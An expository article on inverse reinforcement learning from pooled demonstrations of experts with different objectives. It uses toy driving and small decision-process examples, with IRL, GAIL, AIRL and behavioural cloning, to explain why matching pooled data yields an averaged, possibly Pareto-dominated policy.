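# Inverse reinforcement learning from mixed experts: why it averages them, and how methods seek non-dominated behaviour

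## Demonstrations, rewards and dominance

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever an agent does in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from recordings of someone who already does the task well, looks for a reward function that would explain them, and usually goes on to train a program on that reward. IRL is most appealing for tasks that people can do but cannot put into a formula. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, choice of lane and more. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could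 not state how much weight they gave each factor.

Their method learns from one expert, whereas *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) considers a learner with recordings of two. One driver cares more about speed, the other more about saving energy, and the recordings include no rewards. Each driver may be doing as well as possible by their own priorities. Even so, a way of driving fitted to both sets of recordings together can be slower and use more energy than another way the car could have been driven.

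### States, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state; for the car, that might be its position and speed, the traffic ahead and the charge in the battery. The driver takes an action, such as pressing the accelerator, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

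J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

With several objectives, the reward and the return J(π) both become vectors, with one number per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, point out that single-number returns rank all policies, whereas vector returns leave many pairs unranked, for example when one policy is better on speed and the other on energy. Preference weights make all policies comparable again. These are non-negative numbers, one per objective, which by convention sum to 1, and a policy's score is the weighted sum w · J(π). Here, an expert is a person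 or program whose behaviour has been recorded and who is assumed to pursue their own weighting well.

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates this. The road is straight, endless and unchanging, so there is only one state, and the driver has three actions. Each step gives one reward for speed and another for energy saved, and γ is 0.9.

| Action at every step | Reward per step (speed, energy saved) | Return | Score at weights (0.8, 0.2) | Score at weights (0.2, 0.8) |
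|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (0.3, 0.1) | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Steady | (0.2, 0.2) | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Slow | (0.1, 0.3) | (1, 3) | 1.4 | 2.6 |

A driver with weights (0.8, 0.2) drives fast and one with weights (0.2, 0.8) drives slowly. Both are experts.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In its simplest form, the IRL problem is to find a reward function that makes an expert's behaviour optimal, given that behaviour, the states, the actions and the transition dynamics. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) stated the problem in roughly these terms, and its abstract names the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that far too many reward functions meet this condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the most extreme example, a reward of zero everywhere. This reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it always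 solves the problem without explaining the expert's behaviour.

Excluding the zero reward does not help much. On the toy road, if w is the weight on speed, driving fast scores 1 + 2w, driving steadily scores 2 and driving slowly scores 3 − 2w. Fast driving wins for every w above one half, so the learner cannot tell a driver with weight 0.6 from one with weight 0.9, however many hours of fast driving it records.

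Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes two changes to a reward that never alter which policy is best. One is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The other, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. When these terms are summed along a journey with discounting, they cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the driver's actions.

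Other differences between rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. Two rewards may lead to the same driving on every dry road in the recordings but quite different driving on ice. We cannot tell from the recordings which reward is right, so every IRL method adds its own rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. This ambiguity exists even with a single expert. With a second expert who has different weights, there may also be no informative reward under which both experts behave optimally.

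### Return is linear in how a policy spends its time

Much of what follows rests on one piece of algebra. Take a policy π and ask what discounted share of its time goes to each pair of state s and action a. These shares make up the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ sum over t of γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The bracket 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1; Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, use the same scaling. The return adds up rewards in order of time. Nothing prevents us from adding up the same terms pair by pair instead, which gives

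J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · sum over (s, a) of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a)

So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward function of this kind, and averaging two occupancy measures averages their returns. On the toy road, a policy with 70 per cent fast driving and 30 per cent slow driving returns 10 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 2.4 for speed and 10 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.6 for energy. This equals the weighted average of the fast and slow returns, 0.7 × (3, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 3).

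The occupancy measure has one entry for every state and action, which is far too many for a real road. Abbeel and Ng work with a shorter summary. They pick a list of features φ, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals

μ(π) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

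and since the weights do not change over time, they come out of the sum: the return is w · μ(π). Where the features are the objectives' own rewards, μ(π) is simply the vector return.

Suppose a driver flips a coin before setting off and follows one of two policies for the whole journey. Abbeel and Ng conclude that the feature expectations of this mixture are the average of the two policies' feature expectations, weighted by the coin's probabilities. They stress that the driver flips the coin only once per journey. Flipping it again at every step generally produces a different policy, with a different occupancy measure.

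The other conclusion concerns imitation. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The learner then does about as well as the expert on the expert's true reward without ever having identified it, so the ambiguity described in the last few paragraphs matters much less for pure imitation. But the inequality bounds the absolute difference in performance, so it limits improvement as much as loss. A learner that matches the feature expectations of its data cannot do much better than the data on any weighting of those features, though this matters little when the data come from one excellent expert.

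### Dominance and the Pareto front

Dominance makes it possible to rank some vector returns without agreed weights. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no available policy dominates is non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal, and the returns of all such policies form the Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues note that anyone who always wants more of each objective can find a favourite on the front, whatever their exact trade-off.

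Weak Pareto optimality is easy to confuse with Pareto optimality, but it is a weaker condition. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) says that one return strictly dominates another when it is better on every objective, and calls a return weakly Pareto-optimal when no other return strictly dominates it. In the paper's example, (1, 2) dominates (1, 1) but does not strictly dominate it, because they tie on the first objective. If these were the only two returns available, (1, 1) would be weakly Pareto-optimal, even though choosing it would lose value on the second objective and gain nothing on the first.

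If every weight is positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum of returns must be non-dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This argument fails if a weight can be zero. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows zero weights and still describes the policy that solves the weighted problem as Pareto-optimal. But at weights (1, 0), the returns (1, 2) and (1, 1) both score 1, so an optimiser may stop at either, even though the first dominates the second. Similarly, an expert who did not care about energy could waste it without lowering their score.

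A non-dominated policy need not maximise any weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose steady driving on the toy road returned (1.8, 1.8) instead of (2, 2). Neither fast nor slow driving dominates it, yet no weights would select it, because the larger of their weighted returns, 1 + 2w and 3 − 2w, is never below 2. Steady driving then sits in a dent in the front. Randomising removes the dent, because a driver who tosses a fair coin between fast and slow gets (2, 2) on average, which dominates (1.8, 1.8). Sheebaelhamd and colleagues rely on the general result: the returns of all policies that may randomise form a convex polytope, which has no dents. Röpke and colleagues note that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety or accountability, and then the dents can remain. Treating each expert as the maximiser of a weighted sum therefore leaves out a driver who never randomises and whose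 preferred policy lies in a dent.

### Measuring a set of policies by hypervolume

The hypervolume is the most common single-number measure of how good a set of policies is. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it as the size of the region that the set weakly dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. *Good Enough is Better* (2025), a work on alloy design, describes calculating it by drawing a box from each point to the reference point and measuring the union of the boxes.

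The three returns from the toy road are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and the reference point is (0, 0). The boxes have areas 3, 4 and 3, but they overlap, so the area of their union is easier to find by slicing it into vertical strips. The union is 3 high between 0 and 1 on the speed axis, 2 high between 1 and 2, and 1 high between 2 and 3. The hypervolume is therefore 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Removing any one of the three points lowers it to 5, while adding a dominated point such as (1, 1) does not change it.

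*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) attributes much of the measure's popularity to the fact that a set of solutions has a higher hypervolume than any set it dominates. But the hypervolume depends on an arbitrary reference point. Moving that point to (−1, −1) raises the total from 6 to 13, and (3, 1) and (1, 3) now contribute 2 each while (2, 2) still contributes 1. Hypervolumes are comparable only when they share a reference point and a scale for each objective. Computing one also requires the true returns, which the learner does not have, though an experimenter may.

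### Two good experts, one dominated policy

The toy road could also have a fourth action, coasting when traffic allows, with a reward of (0.25, 0.25) per step and so a return of (2.5, 2.5). Neither expert would have a reason to switch, and both would remain non-dominated. At weights (0.8, 0.2), fast driving still scores 2.6 against 2.5 for coasting, and at (0.2, 0.8) slow driving beats coasting by the same margin.

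Suppose a learner pools equal amounts of both drivers' recordings and learns to drive fast half the time and slowly the other half. By linearity, its return is (2, 2), which coasting beats on both objectives. The same policy was non-dominated when only the first three actions were available. Only the available actions have changed, and neither driver's recordings include any coasting.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale with behavioural cloning, which infers no reward and uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. They show that when the pooled data come from experts who all lie on the Pareto front, there is a decision process in which some other policy beats the cloned one by at least 1/(3(1 − γ)) on every objective. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The gap is therefore at least a third of the maximum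 return, and more data does not close it. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. For IRL, the evidence so far is experimental. Kim and colleagues blended two experts' datasets in various proportions, ran IRL on each blend, and report that the policies tended towards a weighted mean of the data.

To find coasting, a learner needs information that is not in the pooled recordings, such as who drove when, what the objectives are, or which journeys were better than others. Neither driver ever coasted, so it is no longer obvious in what sense a car that coasts has learned from them.

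## Why one reward fitted to mixed demonstrations reproduces their average

Suppose an IRL method receives the fast driver's and the slow driver's recordings as one dataset, with no record of who drove when. The argument that it will learn to drive like their average has three premises:

- Matching: the method adjusts its policy until the policy's statistics, meaning its feature expectations or its occupancy measure, equal those of the dataset.
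- Pooling: the dataset's statistics are the experts' own statistics, each weighted by that expert's share of the data.
- Linearity: a policy's return on every objective is a linear function of these statistics.

If the first expert supplied a share p of the data, it follows that

J(learner) = p · J(expert 1) + (1 − p) · J(expert 2)

The learner's return therefore lies on the straight line between the two experts' returns. Where the Pareto front lies beyond that line, some other policy dominates the learner. On the toy road, coasting pushed the front beyond the line.

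Linearity follows from the earlier algebra of occupancy measures and feature expectations. For feature expectations, it requires each objective to be a weighted sum of the chosen features. Pooling holds whenever the statistics are averages over recordings, but the weight p depends on what the method averages over. Averaging over journeys gives a driver with 70 of the 100 journeys a weight of 0.7, while averaging over individual steps gives extra weight to drivers with longer journeys. Matching is the premise that needs checking, because whether it holds depends on the algorithm.

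### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has matching as its stated goal. Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over m recorded journeys:

μ̂ = (1/m) · sum over journeys of [ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

This formula does not depend on who drove each journey. If 70 of 100 journeys come from the fast driver, μ̂ will be close to 0.7 μ(fast) + 0.3 μ(slow), and collecting more journeys in the same proportions only brings it closer.

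The algorithm keeps a list of policies π₀, π₁, …, starting with one picked at random. In each round it looks for the weights that give the recordings the largest lead over every policy on the list:

maximise over w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1: the smallest value, over the listed policies πⱼ, of w · (μ̂ − μ(πⱼ))

Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the reward w · φ and adds it to the list. Once the largest possible lead is below a tolerance ε, the algorithm stops and mixes the listed policies, with one random draw per journey, so that the mixture's feature expectations come as close as possible to μ̂. The objective of the whole procedure is thus

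minimise over π: ‖μ(π) − μ̂‖

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations, and feature matching alone does not choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a rule for choosing: among all the distributions over paths that match the data, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that shows no preferences beyond those the match requires. When actions have predictable outcomes, this distribution has the form

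P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f_ζ is the total of each feature along it, θ is a vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The method fits θ by maximum likelihood:

maximise over θ: the average of log P(ζ | θ) over the recorded paths

The gradient of this objective is the average feature count in the recordings minus the average feature count under the model. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the two averages are equal. Finding the most plausible reward therefore imposes the same condition that Abbeel and Ng use.

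Gleave and Toyer describe maximum causal entropy IRL, the version for environments with random outcomes. It maximises the policy's entropy subject to the matching condition, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers, one for each feature that has to match. Gleave and Toyer also note that the entropy bonus lets the method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so any set of demonstrations has some probability under the model. This helps with human demonstrators, who make mistakes, but it also means that fitting mixed data produces no visible failure. The model assumes a single demonstrator, so it can only treat a disagreement between two consistent drivers as one driver's randomness.

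Ziebart and colleagues fitted their own model to pooled GPS traces, which they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They learned what they call the drivers' collective utility function from 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left turns. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other costs, presumably not all in the same way. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, better than any alternative they tested. Averaging does not obviously hurt performance on this test, which measured how well one reward predicts the routes of a group of drivers. A model could do well even if every route it predicted were slower and used more fuel than some other route.

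### Matching everything

A feature list leaves a learner some freedom, since policies with quite different actions can have the same feature expectations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what happens without a list, when the reward can take any value for each pair of state and action. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and write IRL as

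maximise over c: [ min over π of E_π[c] − H(π) ] − E_data[c] − ψ(c)

Here E_π[c] is the policy's expected discounted cost, H(π) is its entropy and ψ is a penalty on the cost function c. A good c assigns low cost to the recorded behaviour and high cost to all other behaviour.

Ho and Ermon then ask which policy reinforcement learning would find if it were given this cost. They prove that it is the policy that minimises

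ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_data) − H(π)

where ψ*, a function derived from ψ, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the data's. If ψ is constant, so that there is no effective penalty, the policy's occupancy measure equals the data's exactly. The proof sets up one equality constraint for each pair of state and action, and the learned costs are the multipliers on those constraints. On this account IRL is a way of solving a matching problem, and the reward is a by-product of the solution.

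Could a single policy match two experts at once? Ho and Ermon's paper contains the answer, although they consider only one expert. A set of linear equations and the requirement that no entry be negative determine which occupancy measures are possible. Any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the pooled occupancy measure is a possible one, and exactly one policy has it:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / (sum over actions a′ of ρ(s, a′))

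A method that uses only the pooled occupancy measure cannot distinguish two drivers with firm and opposite habits from one driver who randomises between those habits. The randomising driver's policy gives more weight in each state to the expert who spends more time there, so it generally differs from a policy that averages the experts' action probabilities state by state.

Exact matching is impractical in large environments. As Ho and Ermon point out, a finite set of recordings contains no trace of most state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid all of them. Their practical algorithm, GAIL, therefore uses a softer comparison. A classifier called the discriminator estimates, for each pair, the probability D(s, a) that it came from the data and not from the policy. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes its objective in a form that, with the entropy term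 included, gives the contest

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_data[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, while the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that, with the best possible discriminator, this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) minus the entropy term. Coasting is penalised because neither driver ever coasted, so the discriminator can attribute any coasting to the policy with certainty. The entropy term may still put a little probability on coasting, but it rewards randomness and would do the same for any equally rare and useless action.

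When GAIL reaches its optimum, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and leaves no usable reward behind. Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, repairs this. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

The policy's current action probability goes into the formula, so training the discriminator means learning f. The algorithm collects journeys with the current policy and trains D to separate them from the recordings. It then improves the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), and repeats. The discriminator's training objective is the same as GAIL's. Fu and colleagues state that at the optimum

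f(s, a) = log π*(a | s)

where π* is the policy behind the data. They assume that one optimal expert produced the data. With mixed data, the policy that fits this role is the pooled one, and the ideal reward for an action becomes the logarithm of how often the pool took it in that state.

It is easy to check that this reward leads back to the pooled policy. Give some other policy q the reward log π_pool(a | s) plus the usual bonus for entropy. Its expected reward in state s is

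sum over a of q(a | s) · [ log π_pool(a | s) − log q(a | s) ]

This is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the pooled policy, so it is zero if the two agree in that state and negative otherwise. No policy can score above zero, and the pooled policy scores zero everywhere. Fu and colleagues warn about this kind of reward for a different reason. In several of their experiments, it only encouraged mimicry of the expert and failed to produce good behaviour after they changed the environment.

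### Three actions and two experts

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove their theorem about behavioural cloning with an example that has one state and three actions. Action A is worth (1, 0) per step, action B is worth (0, 1), and a compromise action is worth (5/6, 5/6). One expert always takes A and the other always takes B. Both experts are on the Pareto front, since the compromise is worse than A on the first objective and worse than B on the second. The expert who takes A also maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, provided that the first has more than 5/6 of the weight.

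The dataset contains equal numbers of steps from each expert. Cloning chooses the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. With a single state, that policy copies the recorded frequencies, half A and half B. On each objective it returns 0.5/(1 − γ), whereas always taking the compromise returns 0.83/(1 − γ). The difference is the 1/(3(1 − γ)) in the theorem, and it is the same for any dataset size.

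Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set the compromise's reward at 0.5 + α on each objective and choose α = 1/3, which gives 5/6. The clone is dominated for any α between 0 and 0.5, and the gap approaches half of the largest possible return as α approaches 0.5. The experts' shares need not be equal either. If a share p of the steps comes from the first expert, the clone earns (p, 1 − p) per step, which the compromise dominates for any p from 1/6 to 5/6. For more lopsided pools, a policy that usually takes the majority expert's action and otherwise takes the compromise dominates the clone.

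### The same example with IRL

The theorem covers cloning. A method that infers a reward might do better, since someone who knew that the experts cared about these two objectives could spot the compromise in the list of actions. To check, we work through maximum-entropy IRL on the same example.

The features are the two objectives, so an action worth (x, y) has reward θ₁x + θ₂y. Actions never affect the next state, so the maximum-entropy policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Because the experts are symmetric, the fit gives both objectives the same weight θ. A and B then each have reward θ, and the compromise has reward 5θ/3.

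Now add the two objectives together. A and B are each worth 1 in total and the compromise is worth 5/3. The data average 1 per step. A policy that took the compromise at all would average more than 1, because no available action is worth less than 1 and could bring the average back down. To match the data, the probability of the compromise must be zero. The formula gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + 2 exp(−2θ/3))

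which reaches zero only as θ goes to minus infinity. At θ = −3 the policy still takes the compromise about 6 per cent of the time, and at θ = −6 about 1 per cent. Every further decrease makes the data more likely, so the fit never settles.

The learned reward thus treats both objectives as harmful, although each expert was pursuing one of them. For A and B both to be optimal, the weights must be equal and θ must be at least 5θ/3, which is true only if θ is zero or negative. Apart from the uninformative zero reward, only rewards that penalise both objectives explain why nobody took the compromise.

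Feature matching has the same problem. Suppose Abbeel and Ng's algorithm started with the policy that always takes the compromise, which is the best balanced policy available. The data's average features minus this policy's are (0.5 − 0.83, 0.5 − 0.83) per step, so the first weights would be negative on both objectives. To match the data, the algorithm would then move to a policy that takes A or B.

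### Adding an action that nobody wants

The result changes if we add a fourth action, idling, which is worth (0, 0) and which neither expert ever takes. The policy can now take the compromise and still match the data, as long as it idles often enough to bring the average back to 1. Each use of the compromise adds 2/3 more than the average, and each use of idling takes away 1, so matching requires

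(2/3) · exp(5θ/3) = 1

and therefore θ = 0.6 × ln 1.5, or about +0.24. Both weights are now positive. The experts' failure to idle is evidence that they value the objectives, and in this fit it outweighs their failure to compromise.

| Action | Worth per step | Share of data | Reward from two weights | Policy matched with two weights | Reward with one number per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
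| A | (1, 0) | 50% | 0.24 | 25% | −0.69 |
| B | (0, 1) | 50% | 0.24 | 25% | −0.69 |
| Compromise | (0.83, 0.83) | 0% | 0.41 | 30% | minus infinity |
| Idle | (0, 0) | 0% | 0 | 20% | minus infinity |

The matched policy does not look much like the data, since it spends half its time on two actions that no expert took. Because it had to match the data's features, it still earns (0.5, 0.5) per step, and the compromise still dominates it.

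The fitted reward leads to a better action than the policy learned with it. If we keep the fitted weights, drop the entropy bonus and choose the action with the highest reward, we get the compromise, which has a reward of 0.41, against 0.24 for A and B. Neither expert took this action, and it beats their average on both objectives. Finding it requires knowing what the two objectives are and how much of each an unused action would bring, and a list of recorded actions contains neither.

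The difference between matching and optimising is even clearer when Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from idling. The data score higher than idling by the same amount on both objectives, so the first weights are equal and positive, and reinforcement learning returns the compromise. The algorithm can then match the data exactly by choosing the compromise for 60 per cent of journeys and idling for the other 40 per cent, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, even though idling contributes nothing and the compromise alone would score 5/6 on both objectives.

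The improvement from full optimisation is also fragile, because in this example it picks the compromise only if each expert supplies between about 46 and 54 per cent of the data. Outside that range it copies the majority expert. With 60 per cent of the data from the first expert, for instance, the fitted weights are about +0.64 and −0.16, and the action with the highest reward is A. Copying one expert is at least non-dominated, but the result no longer reflects the minority expert's preferences.

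Some methods, such as AIRL and Ho and Ermon's unrestricted IRL, can give each action a separate reward. The ideal reward is then the logarithm of the action's frequency in the pool, which is −0.69 for A and B and minus infinity for the compromise and for idling. The learner has no reason to rank the compromise above idling, because neither appears in the data. With the entropy bonus, the best policy is half A and half B. Without it, every mixture of A and B is equally good, and the compromise is never among the best policies. A more flexible reward fits the recordings better here, but it also removes the only way the learner could use knowledge of the objectives to evaluate an action that nobody demonstrated.

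### Ways to break the argument

Fully optimising the two-weight reward breaks the matching premise, because the policy finally used is not the one that matched the pool during training. Ziebart and colleagues did something similar when they predicted each taxi driver's most likely route, since their model gives the highest probability to the route with the highest reward. Abbeel and Ng offer another way to break the premise, in which a person can test the listed policies and pick an acceptable one instead of mixing them. In the four-action example, that person would find the compromise on the list, and the extra information would come from their judgement.

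Restricting the reward can also make matching impossible. Suppose we go back to the original three actions and require both weights to be non-negative, since both objectives are good. The best fit then gives both a weight of zero, so the policy takes each action a third of the time and earns about (0.61, 0.61) per step. This is better than the data, but only because choosing at random sometimes picks the compromise. Always taking the compromise would be much better still. Ho and Ermon warn that a learner may fail to imitate the expert if the allowed class contains no reward that explains the expert's behaviour.

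Knowing the signs of the weights is more useful if the learner no longer has to match the demonstrations' average features exactly. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) says that with feature matching, the learner's expected cost under the demonstrator's unknown weights only equals the average cost of the demonstrations. It contrasts this with an earlier approach by Syed and Schapire, which requires the learner to be at least as good as the average demonstration on every feature and strictly better on at least one. The compromise meets this requirement, but half A and half B does not. Both approaches use the same data, but Syed and Schapire's treats the pool's average as a minimum for the learner to exceed.

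The learner doesn't have to pool the demonstrations if it knows, or can work out, which expert produced each one. It can then fit a separate reward to each expert, which avoids averaging across experts.

The linearity premise fails if the features leave out something an expert cared about. Suppose the only feature in the three-action example is the first objective. Maximum-entropy IRL still matches 0.5 on that objective, but nothing controls the second, which comes out at about 0.69. The omission happens to help here, but it could as easily hurt. Occupancy matching avoids this problem because it does not rely on a list of features.

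Kim and colleagues claim only that policies learned from blended datasets tend towards a weighted mean of the data, and we think "tend" is the right strength. Exact equality holds when the reward is flexible enough, the policy and discriminator are fully trained, and the entropy bonus does not pull the policy away from the data. Real training runs meet these conditions approximately at best. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues support their theorem on cloning with experiments in three small benchmark environments, where cloning the pooled data of two extreme experts did not converge to the Pareto front as the dataset grew. For adversarial IRL with neural networks, the matching results give reason to expect the same, but they do not guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

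## Different kinds of average, and when averaging does no harm

There are several ways to average two drivers. Someone could toss a coin before each journey and drive like one of them all the way. They could toss the coin again at every moment and do whatever the chosen driver would do there. Or they could average the actions, pressing the accelerator halfway between one driver's pressure and the other's. Only the single toss per journey is certain to give a return on the straight line between the experts' returns. (Averaging the experts' inferred rewards is another operation again, and belongs with the methods that use it.)

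### One coin per run or one coin per step

A world with two states is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of coin tossing. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in state 1 earns a reward of (1, 0), staying in state 2 earns (0, 1), and moving earns nothing. Every run starts in state 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Expert 1 cares only about the first objective. It stays in state 1 forever, would move straight back from state 2, and earns (10, 0). Expert 2 cares only about the second objective. It moves to state 2 immediately and stays there. The first step gives no reward, so expert 2 earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the second objective, or (0, 9).

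With one toss per run, the average is (5, 4.5). With a toss at every step, the agent leaves whichever state it is in half the time, because the experts disagree in both. After the first step it is equally likely to be in either state, so its discounted time is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 in state 1 and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 in state 2. Because it keeps switching between the experts' plans, it spends half of that time moving, which earns no reward, and its average is only (2.75, 2.25).

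Which of these does behavioural cloning learn? Suppose the dataset contains equal numbers of state-action pairs drawn from each expert's occupancy measure. All of expert 1's pairs are "stay in state 1". Expert 2's are 10 per cent "move from state 1" and 90 per cent "stay in state 2". In the pool, these three pairs make up 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Cloning copies the frequencies within each state, so the clone leaves state 1 with probability 5/55 = 1/11 at each step and never leaves state 2. If x is its return on the first objective and y its return on the second, then

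x = (10/11)(1 + 0.9x), which gives x = 5

y = (10/11)(0.9y) + (1/11)(9), which gives y = 4.5

So the clone has exactly the same expected return as one toss per run, because its occupancy measure is the same. But it behaves differently in every single run. It stays in state 1 for ten steps on average and then leaves for good, which neither expert ever does.

| Policy | Chance of leaving state 1 | Chance of leaving state 2 | Return |
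|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 1 | (10, 0) |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 0 | (0, 9) |
| One toss per run | 0 or 1 for the whole run | 1 or 0 for the whole run | (5, 4.5) |
| One toss per step | 1/2 | 1/2 | (2.75, 2.25) |
| Clone of discounted samples | 1/11 | 0 | (5, 4.5) |
| Clone of 100-step recordings | 1/101 | 0 | (9.1, 0.8) |

In the last row, the dataset instead holds one 100-step recording from each expert, and every step counts equally. State 1 then has 100 examples of staying and only one of moving, so the clone rarely leaves it. The clone's return is still on the line between the experts' returns, but much closer to expert 1's, although each expert supplied half the data.

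This calculation contradicts a diagram caption in the paper by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues that proved the theorem on cloning. According to the caption, cloning pooled data converges to the average occupancy measure if the objective works at the level of trajectories, and to the average policy if it works at the level of states. The average policy here is an equal mix of the experts' action probabilities in each state. But the objective they analyse sums log π(a | s) over individual state-action pairs drawn from the experts' occupancy measures. This is a state-level objective, yet its limit is the average occupancy measure. Cloning would give the average policy only if each expert contributed equally in every state, for example by labelling every state with the action they would take. The theorem is not affected, because its example has only one state, where the two averages are identical.

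### Averaging the actions themselves

In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. They clone this driver with a policy that can only output a fixed-width bell curve of steering angles. The best fit centres the curve between left and right, so the car drives into the obstacle.

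Return is linear in how often a policy takes each action, but usually not in the action's numerical value, so the linearity argument does not rule out harm from averaging those values. Steering at an angle of zero is different from choosing −1 or +1 by coin toss, and its return can be worse than both experts' on every objective.

The mean action can also be better than a mixture of the two experts' actions. Suppose one driver travels at speed 1 and another at speed 3, and energy use equals the square of speed. Spending half the time at each speed gives an average speed of 2 and an average energy use of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Driving at speed 2 all the time is just as fast and uses only 4, so the mean action dominates the mixture. Whether a mean action is a good compromise or causes a crash depends on what lies between the two demonstrated behaviours, and the demonstrations may contain no information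 about that.

### Covering every expert or keeping only one

Ke and colleagues trace the crash to the way the learner measures its distance from the data. They work with f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For a data distribution p, a learner's distribution q and a convex function f,

D_f(p, q) = sum over x of q(x) · f( p(x)/q(x) )

The two members of the family that matter most here are the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The forward KL divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q), becomes infinite if the experts do something that the learner never does. Minimising it is mode-covering, so the learner spreads out to include every expert, even if it has to include bad actions in between. The reverse KL divergence, the sum of q · log(q/p), penalises the learner heavily for doing things that the experts almost never do. Minimising it is mode-seeking,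 so the learner settles on one cluster of behaviour and drops the others.

For example, a car approaches a tree, and the data contain 49.5 per cent left turns, 49.5 per cent right turns and 1 per cent driving straight on. Suppose the learner can represent only two policies. The committed policy turns left 98 per cent of the time, turns right 1 per cent of the time and drives straight on 1 per cent of the time. The straddling policy drives straight on 50 per cent of the time and turns each way 25 per cent of the time.

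| Learner's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.191 |
| Straddling | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.193 |

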